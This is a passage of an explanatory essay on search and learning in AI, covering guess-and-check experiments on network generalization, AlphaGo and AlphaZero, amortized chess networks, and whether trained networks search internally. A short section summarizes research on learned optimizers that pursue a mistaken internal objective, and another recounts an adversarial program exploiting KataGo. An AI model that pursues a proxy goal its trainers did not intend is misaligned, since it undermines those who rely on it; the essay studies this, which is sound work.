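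Techniques that restrain the weights during training don't explain it either. The networks in the table were trained without them. Adding random cropping of the images and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, raised Inception's score only to 89.05%.

So something must favour some of the perfectly fitting settings over others, and the two main candidates are the network's design and the path that gradient descent takes. The two networks in the table have about the same number of weights and both fit the training images perfectly, but Inception, which is designed for images, did 33 points better on new ones. To see how the path can matter, suppose a program has to choose two weights so that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent can only move in the direction (1, 2), because the slope has that direction everywhere, so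 it always stops at (1, 2), the solution closest to the start. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this holds for linear models in general and suggested that something similar might happen in deep networks.

### Guessing the weights

If networks generalize because of their design, then weights picked at random should generalize about as well as weights found by gradient descent, provided they fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). Their guess-and-check program drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, tested the network on the training images, and repeated this until a network got them all right. This is clearly search, in the crudest form of Newell and Simon's generate-and-test.

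The networks had more than 10,000 weights, and the task was to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. Networks of this size can fit the examples perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more of the space. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the two methods match only if one compares networks with similar training losses. Without that adjustment SGD does much better, because most of the guessed networks have high losses.

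Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that SGD's advantage over guessing depends on the scale of the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing to 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD scored 83.6% on new digits and guessing 82.8%. Weights this large make the loss tiny as soon as the classifications are right, so the slopes vanish and training effectively stops. With the smaller starting weights normally used in practice, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because the scale of the weights makes no difference to a guessed network's classifications. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly, it improved nearly all of them. The networks that generalize best must therefore be rare among those that fit, at least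 with so few examples.

They also tried wider networks, with more units per layer, and deeper ones, with more layers. Extra width helped SGD but not guessing, so they attributed that benefit to the training method. Extra depth made guessing worse and didn't help SGD, which they attributed to the design of the network. They doubted that the result for depth would hold with more data, but couldn't check because guessing would take too many tries. A rule that labels images at random gets 16 two-way labels right once in 65,536 tries, and 32 labels right once in 4.3 billion.

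Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had avoided this limit by estimating what guessing would produce. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and repeated this a million times with the same 10,000 training images but different random starts. They then grouped the trained networks by how they labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. For comparison, they estimated how often random weights that fit the training images would produce each set of labels. They made this estimate with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes randomly weighted networks exactly if the layers are infinitely wide.

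The two methods agreed closely, with the same few tens of the 10³⁰ sets accounting for 90% of the probability under both. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the estimate of guessing. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because the mapping from weights to functions gives simple functions far more of the space than complicated ones, and that SGD matters less. Their evidence depends on how well infinitely wide networks approximate real ones, and Peleg and Hein doubted that it applies to the networks people use.

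The network's design matters a great deal. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues reproduced Chiang's results with a different loss function, but not with a different architecture, which they called an "unbiased learner".

The conflict between these results may come down to the amount of data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program flipped a few weights at random at a time, kept a running estimate of how common each combination was, and favoured moves towards the rarer ones. Once it had visited all combinations about equally often, the estimates showed how many networks had each one. The biggest runs took more than 600 hours. From these estimates, Pakman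 and colleagues could work out the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data perfectly, without having to find one by chance.

| Training images | Typical fitting network, digits | Gradient descent, digits | Lead of gradient descent, digits | Lead of gradient descent, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points | 27.1 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points | 14.4 points |
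| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points | 9.1 points |

These figures are for the smallest network. With more data, the choice between guessing and gradient descent generally mattered less, but there were exceptions. In a deeper network trained on digits, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. It is unknown whether the lead would disappear with ordinary weights and millions of examples.

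Fan, Sandlund and Ko offer an explanation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). They trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of a set of 60,000 digits. The networks trained on more data also had a low loss on the smallest set, so training on that set could in principle have reached the same settings. It never did, because those settings occupied too small a part of the space. Each added example removes settings that fit by accident, so the good settings make up a larger share of those left.

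The theoretical results are mixed too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network like the one with weights *a* and *b*, except that it multiplies whole tables of numbers. Its task is to reconstruct a table from a few measurements, given that every row is a mixture of a few patterns. The paper proves that as the tables in the middle get wider, guessing gets worse, until it does no better than ignoring the data. As the network gets deeper, guessing improves until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments. The result for width makes sense, because each entry in the product of two very wide random tables is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent of each other. Knowing some of them then doesn't help to predict the rest, as with the three boxes that were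 each full or empty.

Nobody could build a large network by guessing its weights at random, even where guessing would give a network as good as training does. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like a particular trained language model with 31 million weights. It is about one in 10 to the power 360 million, which they compared to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The chance of hitting any good model is higher, but surely still hopelessly small. They favour the view that the architecture makes simple functions plentiful, so the optimizer only has to lower the loss without avoiding them.

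On this evidence, "search" is a reasonable and useful word for training. To ask whether gradient descent matters, researchers had to treat the weights as a space and compare different ways of moving through it. The answer also partly supports the critics, because the shape of the space, which the designer fixes before any search starts, accounts for much of the result. Its share seems to grow with the amount of data.

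### What a classifier does with a picture

A trained image classifier does not resemble any of these procedures. The digit network from the first section performs the same 406,528 multiplications whether the digit is neat or barely legible.

Khemani, in *Search Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network with five labels that might respond to a picture of a bear with 0.2 for horse, 0.1 for cow, 0 for giraffe, 0.4 for bear and 0.3 for lion. The network computes all five scores in the same forward pass, rather than testing one label, rejecting it and moving on to another, and no score affects what it computes next. Choosing the highest score could be called a search over five candidates, but it takes only four comparisons and happens after the pass has finished.

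The forward pass has no goal test either. Training measured the error against each picture's label, but a new picture has no label, so the network can't check its answer. If the picture shows a teapot, one of the five animals still gets the highest score. More time doesn't help, because the calculation has a fixed number of steps and repeating it gives the same numbers.

A program could do the same job by searching. It might draw each of the five animals in 1,000 poses under 100 kinds of lighting and compare all 500,000 drawings with the photograph. The drawings are its candidates, and the comparison is its test. It could reject the teapot because no drawing matches, and it could try more poses if it had more time. This is direct optimization, whereas the classifier is amortized optimization because the heavy computation relating pictures to animals took place during training. The two programs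 might give the same answer to every photograph of a bear, so "search" here describes how a program works rather than the task it performs.

Darwiche (2017), a computer scientist at UCLA, made much the same contrast in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* To find a dog in a picture, model-based AI represents knowledge about dogs and reasons with it. Function-based AI fits a function from pixels to labels, and the function must be quick to evaluate. Darwiche thought that we learn more about the tasks than about the networks from deep learning's successes. Any behaviour can be written as a function from inputs to outputs. The surprise was that for recognizing objects, and for some work with speech and text, the function is compact enough to store and simple enough to estimate from data. These tasks are more like Nim, where a short rule replaces the whole game tree, than like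 chess as Shannon saw it.

Darwiche's view of which tasks belong in this class is out of date. He asked pointedly whether such systems could pass a science test for middle-school pupils, and language models now do so easily. But it is still worth asking, as he did, whether each task's function is compact.

He also thought the popular label "curve fitting" undersold the rich structure of the functions that networks encode. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, uses the label as a criticism. Pearl objects that a fitted function captures which things occur together but cannot by itself predict what would happen if someone intervened. A program trained on weather records can learn that a falling barometer precedes a storm, but it can't learn from the records alone that pushing the needle down won't cause one.

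Pearl's criticism applies equally to search and gradient descent if both use the same data. A grid search using the weather records would produce the same curve as gradient descent. The criticism is stronger at run time, because look-ahead requires a model that gives the consequences of actions, including ones nobody has tried. Dijkstra's algorithm has such a model in its map, so it handles a closed road better than the trained distance networks do.

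How a system learned does not determine how it answers. Darwiche noted that a program can learn a model's parameters from data and still need complex reasoning to answer a question. GenMRP, for example, fits road costs and then runs Dijkstra's algorithm on them. A network that computes its output through a fixed sequence of arithmetic may also look ahead, and there is evidence that some deep networks trained on games do. Darwiche's example of a system that people mistook for a pure function was AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before. AlphaGo contained neural networks but chose its moves by searching a tree, although many people, including some AI researchers, believed that it was just a neural network.

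## Programs that join tree search to learned networks, from 2016

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one. The methods that worked in chess had not worked well in Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, and because nobody had found a good evaluation function for Go.

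*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to shrink a game tree. A program can reduce the depth by stopping early and estimating the result, as Shannon's chess machine did. It can also reduce the width by examining only the moves a good player might choose. The paper's program, AlphaGo, used a neural network for each.

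### Monte Carlo tree search

Earlier Go programs used rollouts instead of an evaluation function. In a rollout, the program plays quick, partly random moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, and records who won. One rollout is very weak evidence, but if Black wins 70 out of 100, Black's position is probably good.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, keeps a tree of positions in memory and stores, for each move, how often the program has tried it and the average result. The program uses these results to decide where to look next. It then repeats four steps.

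1. Starting from the present position, it follows moves down the tree, choosing at each turn a move that has scored well or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. It scores the new position with a rollout.
4. It adds the score to the average of every move on the path it followed.

Each repetition is a simulation. After thousands of them the program plays the move it has tried most often.

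Monte Carlo tree search is explicit search. It runs most of its simulations on promising lines and can return a move whenever it is stopped. Its choice approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but it guarantees nothing after a limited number, whereas alpha-beta always returns the minimax result for its depth. Go programs of this kind had reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo.

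### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

AlphaGo's policy network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. They then trained a copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself and adjusting its weights to win more often. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Without look-ahead, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

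The value network estimates who will win. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorized them, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the strong policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

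AlphaGo's search tried the moves with high probabilities first. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout. The version that used this average won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

The copy of the policy network that only imitated humans guided the search better than the copy that played better on its own. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas the stronger copy had learned to concentrate on one. A search needs a range of candidates to compare.

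### How the search selects a move

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how a single network replaced AlphaGo's separate ones. The network gives a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program also dropped rollouts, so the network's value alone scores each new position.

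At every step down the tree, the search selects the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. In this invented example, c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits.

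| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | **0.50** |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The search selects A, applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and continues until it reaches a position outside the tree. Suppose the network values that position at −0.30 for the player choosing between A, B and C. A now has 12 visits, and its average falls to 0.25. With 17 visits in all, A's total is 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 and B's is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the next simulation tries B.

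The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often, so the network's probabilities matter most at the start and the results of looking ahead gradually outweigh them. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that the search can find good moves to which the network gives very low probabilities.

### The training loop

In AlphaGo Zero the search also trains the network.

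1. The network starts with random weights.
2. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, who won.
3. Gradient descent fits the network to these records. The probabilities move towards the visit shares, and the value moves towards the result of the game.
4. If the new network, using search, wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, it takes over. The program returns to step 2.

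The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing. Here z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the value the network gave, π is a move's share of the visits, and p is the probability the network gave that move. Suppose that in the example above the search ends with 25% of its visits on A, 70% on B and 5% on C. The network had given them 60%, 30% and 10%, so the second part of the loss is 1.09. If training shifts the probabilities to 40%, 50% and 10%, it falls to 0.83, and it would reach its minimum of 0.75 if they matched the visit shares exactly.

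The next time the program reaches this position or a similar one, its search starts from probabilities that favour B, so it can use its simulations to explore what happens after B. It therefore tends to find better moves than the last search did, and these become the new targets. Samuel's checkers program also learned from its own look-ahead, but AlphaGo Zero's value network learns from the actual results of games, which the program cannot distort by changing its own scores.

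Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber found the same loop independently and tested it on the board game Hex. Their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), describes the loop as separating planning from generalization. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that both are needed because a search finds a strong move in one position but does not generalize to others, while a network can apply what the search found to positions that have not been searched.

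AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of starting to train.

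AlphaZero, which came later that year, used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game and no knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on about 5,000 specialized chips. It then played 100 games at a minute a move against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

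Chess programmers had long thought alpha-beta inherently better for chess than Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and colleagues suggested that alpha-beta might lose this advantage when a network scores the positions, because every network makes large errors on some of them. Suppose White can reach ten positions that are all worth 0, and the network wrongly gives one of them 0.9. Minimax takes the highest score, 0.9, whereas a plain average gives 0.09. The error still draws more visits to that position in Monte Carlo tree search, but those visits examine the positions that follow it, which tends to correct the score.

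### Direct and amortized optimization

AlphaZero combines the two approaches that the first section called direct and amortized optimization. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, surveys the second, which is useful whenever someone has to solve many similar problems. Let x be a case, such as a chess position, y a possible answer, such as a move, and f(y; x) the cost of giving answer y in case x. Direct optimization computes

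y*(x) = the y with the lowest f(y; x),

and starts afresh for every x. Amortized optimization chooses the weights θ of a function ŷ that maps cases to answers:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average of f(ŷ(x; θ); x) over many cases x.

It does this once, and afterwards the answer to any case is ŷ(x; θ*). The first formula minimizes over answers and the second over weights. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that the second needs no solved cases. If solved cases are available, a developer can instead minimize the average difference between ŷ(x; θ) and the known answer y*(x), which is how AlphaZero's network learns from its searches.

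Finding a square root can illustrate both direct and amortized methods. For a number x, the error of an answer y is (y² − x)². A direct method can keep halving a range. To find the root of 100 between 0 and 128, it tries 64, 32 and 16, which are too big, then 8, which is too small, then 12, which is too big, and then 10, which is right. An amortized method could fit a straight line to two solved cases, 1 (root 1) and 4 (root 2), which gives ŷ = (x + 2)/3. With one addition and one division, the line gives 1.42 for 2.25, close to the true root of 1.5, but it gives 34 for 100, whose root is 10.

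Extra computation helps a direct method with the question it is working on. With unlimited time, a chess search would follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly. A fitted function, like the image classifier in the previous section, improves only with further training, not with extra time per question. Even unlimited training gives only the best possible fit to the examples, so a network that learns to imitate a weak player perfectly will play weakly.

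Search and function fitting also need different amounts of data. A chess search needs the rules and some way of scoring positions. A fitted function usually needs a large collection of cases, and if it learns from solved cases, something must first produce the solutions. AlphaZero used its own tree searches to produce them.

The halving method finds the root of 100 as reliably as the root of 2.25, whereas the fitted line is badly wrong outside the range of its examples. This difference also affects how well people can predict a system. A fitted function tends to stay close to the behaviour in its training examples. A powerful search may return an answer unlike any before because that answer scores best, so its past behaviour is a weaker guide.

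Most strong programs combine search with learning, so these contrasts apply only to pure cases. AlphaZero's search scores positions with a learned network, so it inherits that network's errors on unfamiliar positions. In early 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat KataGo, an open-source Go program based on AlphaGo Zero's method, by slowly surrounding its stones with a large ring, a tactic found by another program trained to exploit KataGo. KataGo's network misjudged these rings, and its search did not look far enough ahead to correct the error in time. KataGo's developer later added such positions to its training.

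### How much strength search adds

The AlphaGo Zero team trained a larger network for 40 days and measured how well it played with and without search. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of games. Each program had five seconds a move.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
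| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though nobody could check this by playing. The last two rows show that a network that only picked its most probable move was almost as strong as the 2015 program, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Two years of better training had made up for nearly all of the strength the older program gained by looking ahead.

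A more recent experiment varied the amount of search in smaller steps. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess network that its developers rated at 1,658 with no search and at 3,251 with 100,000 simulations a move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Each tenfold increase in simulations added nearly 320 points on average, but the last added only 137. Extra computation at run time keeps helping, consistent with the theory, but the benefit shrinks quickly.

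If both training and search make a program stronger, developers can trade one for the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved them at many points during training, and tested them on the largest board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation at run time, until no search remained.

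Whether more training or more search takes less computation overall depends on how much people use the program. Suppose training takes as much computation as choosing a million moves. Training ten times as much adds the computation of nine million moves but saves fourteen-fifteenths of the computation for each move, so it reduces the total after about 9.6 million moves. The computation used in training is "amortized" over those moves, a term borrowed from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over many uses.

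Jones was surprised that computation at run time and computation in training could replace each other so easily. He had expected run-time computation to help much more than the same amount in training, because a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for all of them. Hex on a 9 × 9 board is small enough for his best programs to play perfectly, and the rate at which one kind of computation replaces the other may not hold in games where no program is close to perfect play.

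### Chess without look-ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far amortization could go in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million weights in 16 layers, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

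In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895, within the range of human grandmasters on that site. It cannot have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2,299, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2,711. At those ratings, the network should win only about 9% of the points in games against Stockfish.

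The same tournament included two networks trained by self-play, one from AlphaZero and one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. Each network played in three ways.

| Network | Plays its most probable move | Scores every legal move and plays the best | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

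Ruoss and colleagues' own network belongs in the middle column. They describe it as playing without explicit search, meaning that it does not look further down the tree. But it compares about thirty moves and returns the best one, which is a small explicit search, one move deep, by the definition in the first section. Only the left-hand column involves no comparison of separately scored moves. Leela's network was about as strong without that comparison as Ruoss's was with it, though Leela's developers had adapted its design to chess.

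The network also had trouble finishing won games. Stockfish's data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however many moves away it was, so the network could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. It might switch plans from one move to the next and let the game drift towards a draw. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave them all more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed. The program that played on Lichess therefore relied on a search engine when the game was almost over.

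The label "grandmaster" also needs care, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid it in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because the evidence for it comes from fast online games and matches between programs. None of these networks has played at the slow time limits that grandmasters use in tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating a search is the wrong way to train a program that will play without one. A search might spread its visits over several moves, including some that are good only if the player looks further ahead, but a network without search needs the single move that works best for it. The training games also contain the positions that a searching player reaches, and a weaker player without search reaches different ones. They therefore continued training Leela's network by having it play itself without tree search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to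 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Another copy, trained on puzzles alone, gained the most on puzzles but lost about 260 points of playing strength.

No comparison of ratings can settle whether such a network looks ahead inside its layers.

### The strongest chess programs in 2026

The Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3,444 on 19 April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Both programs now combine tree search with learned networks. Leela began as a network with a search around it. Stockfish began as an alpha-beta program with a hand-written evaluation function, which a small, fast neural network has since replaced. Stockfish's developers trained one version of that network on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish that used the hand-written function.

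In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a new network that added more than 100 points to Leela's strength. A new release of a leading chess program rarely gains more than 50. Versions of Leela that used the network beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts how strongly the squares influence each other according to how chess pieces move.

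Networks without look-ahead remain far behind programs that search. *CHSM8* (2026) rates several recent networks by their results against a deliberately weakened Stockfish. It puts three of Ruoss's networks between 2,403 and 2,584. Matilda, a program that takes candidate moves from a network trained on human games and has Stockfish rank them, scores about 3,009. The program ChessLFM gains about 310 points from its own search but takes 30 times as long per move.

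These figures are rough, because Elo assumes that strength is a single number. With its search, ChessLFM was rated 2,001 against Stockfish, yet it lost to a version of CHSM8 rated 1,890. Ratings from different lists are even harder to compare, so Matilda's 3,009 does not show how it would fare against Leela.

### Search and learning as two methods

Richard Sutton, one of the main developers of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while, but that methods that simply use more computation eventually overtake these programs. Deep Blue's search beat chess programs designed around human understanding, and he saw the same pattern in Go about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily"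 as more computation becomes available.

Sutton thus names two things, search and learning, where Poole and Mackworth's textbook and the University of Washington slide name only search. He says that learning is like search because both can put huge amounts of computation to use, which doesn't make one a kind of the other. Yet he closes by advising that programs should look for good approximations themselves, writing that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". Here, where he is discussing the source of knowledge, learning is itself a search in the textbook's broad sense. He uses the narrow sense when he lists techniques.

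Chess programs since then have given mixed evidence for Sutton's claim about human knowledge. AlphaZero supports it strongly, because its developers discarded all the chess knowledge that Stockfish's developers had built up over many years. Monroe and colleagues' result is evidence against it, since they gained their 100 points by fitting the network's design to the geometry of the chessboard. Sutton could reply that their network still learned its chess from games, and that more computation may eventually make that design unnecessary.

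AlphaZero's training loop is a good test of whether tree search and learning are one method. The whole loop can be accurately described as a search through possible networks, with a tree search inside each step, but this leaves out why the loop works. The tree search improves on the network's choice in one position by computing consequences that the network has not taken into account. Fitting the network then changes its choices in millions of positions that the program has never searched. The loop therefore depends on the search finding better moves than the network does, and on the network generalizing from them so that later searches don't have to start from nothing.

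## Whether trained networks search internally, from 2019

In AlphaZero, people wrote the tree search and the network supplied the guesses that guided it. Training could also produce a network that searches without anyone having programmed it to. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues named and defined this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and researchers have since looked inside trained networks for examples.

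### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching by considering possible caps. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and if it produces a network that is also one, the network is called a mesa-optimizer. This definition of an optimizer is almost the same as that of explicit search, but it also requires the network to contain its own scoring rule.

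The main concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is the scoring rule that a network's internal search might use. If every door is red in the mazes used to train a network to reach doors, the network may learn to look for red things instead. In a maze with blue doors, it would then head competently for the wrong objects.

They expected internal search mainly where situations vary too much for fixed rules to cover. Their toy model measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on separate rules for each of N situations that have nothing in common, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits afresh in every situation. Each situation then gets

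(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As an invented example, let P be 100 and let a search of strength x cost x² bits to build.

| Situations | Bits per situation, rules only | Best search strength | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the model, a search is hardly worth building for one situation but worth the whole budget for a hundred. This result depends largely on assuming that the situations have nothing in common. Chess positions have much in common, which is why Ruoss's network could learn strong play from examples. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that their model was heavily simplified, but they thought that a network trained to play chess well without a tree search would plausibly have to learn something like one. They also predicted that limits on running time would discourage internal search,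 and that a memory carried from one step to the next would encourage it.

Abram Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimization. In selection, an algorithm such as simulated annealing generates and evaluates candidates one after another, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile takes a single path through the world, and every correction along the way matters. The missile may steer by a formula without considering alternatives, much as Brooks's robot Herbert collected cans without comparing plans. A chess program does both, because it controls the course of a game by selecting among lines of play at each move. Demski could not define the distinction precisely, and he wondered whether selection and control were two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

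His distinction is useful because success at a task that seems to need planning shows only effective control. Whether the network also selects depends on four questions about its internal computation:

1. Does it represent several candidates?
2. Does it evaluate them?
3. Does the evaluation change its choice?
4. Does more computation improve the result?

A network that represents one future move is looking ahead, but it has nothing to compare that move with.

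### Searching with a fixed number of layers

Some researchers doubted that ordinary networks could search internally, because a tree search branches, loops and runs for as long as necessary, while a forward pass has a fixed length. Others answered that nobody knows what design an internal optimizer requires, and that deep networks can compute a very wide range of functions.

Work on graphs suggests that a fixed number of layers is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a network checked whether two junctions on a road map are connected by following one road per layer, it would need as many layers as there are roads on the route. It can instead merge paths. The first layer records, for each junction, which junctions are one road away. The next layer adds the records of those neighbours, so each junction's record reaches two roads away, and two more layers extend it to four and then eight.

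Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs up to 3^L links across by an equivalent method, or 243 links with five layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction for depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another. With k layers, the construction searches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 129 steps with ten layers.

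Path merging works because the network has room to record every junction. The tree of possible chess games is far too large for that, so a chess network would have to follow a few lines and judge the rest by their appearance.

A network also has to learn the method in training. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) tested this on graph connectivity. Small transformers learned to search when given the right mix of training examples. An analysis of their activations showed that they merged paths, storing for each junction the set of junctions reachable from it. But training became steadily harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did no better. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps did not remove the difficulty.

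Ye and colleagues traced one cause of transformers' trouble with large graphs to the training examples. Graphs within a network's capacity push training towards path merging, while graphs whose distance across exceeds that capacity push it towards a shortcut based on how many links each junction has. Ordinary transformers learned the exact method when trained only on graphs within capacity. This limit concerns the distance across a graph, not the number of junctions, so it may explain only part of the trouble.

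Path merging is a fairly clear case of internal search. The network represents many routes at once, tests whether any of them connects the two junctions, and answers accordingly. As in breadth-first search, the test is yes-or-no, so the network does not have to rank the routes. In principle, extra layers extend its range, although the 2024 experiments did not find that extra size helped.

### Probes and interventions

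Networks trained on more complex tasks are harder to interpret. Researchers study them mainly with two tools that work on activations, the numbers a network's units compute for a particular input.

A probe is a small separate model trained to predict something, such as the move after next, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. The probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers often train a second one on a network with random weights for comparison.

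A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the model does no planning.

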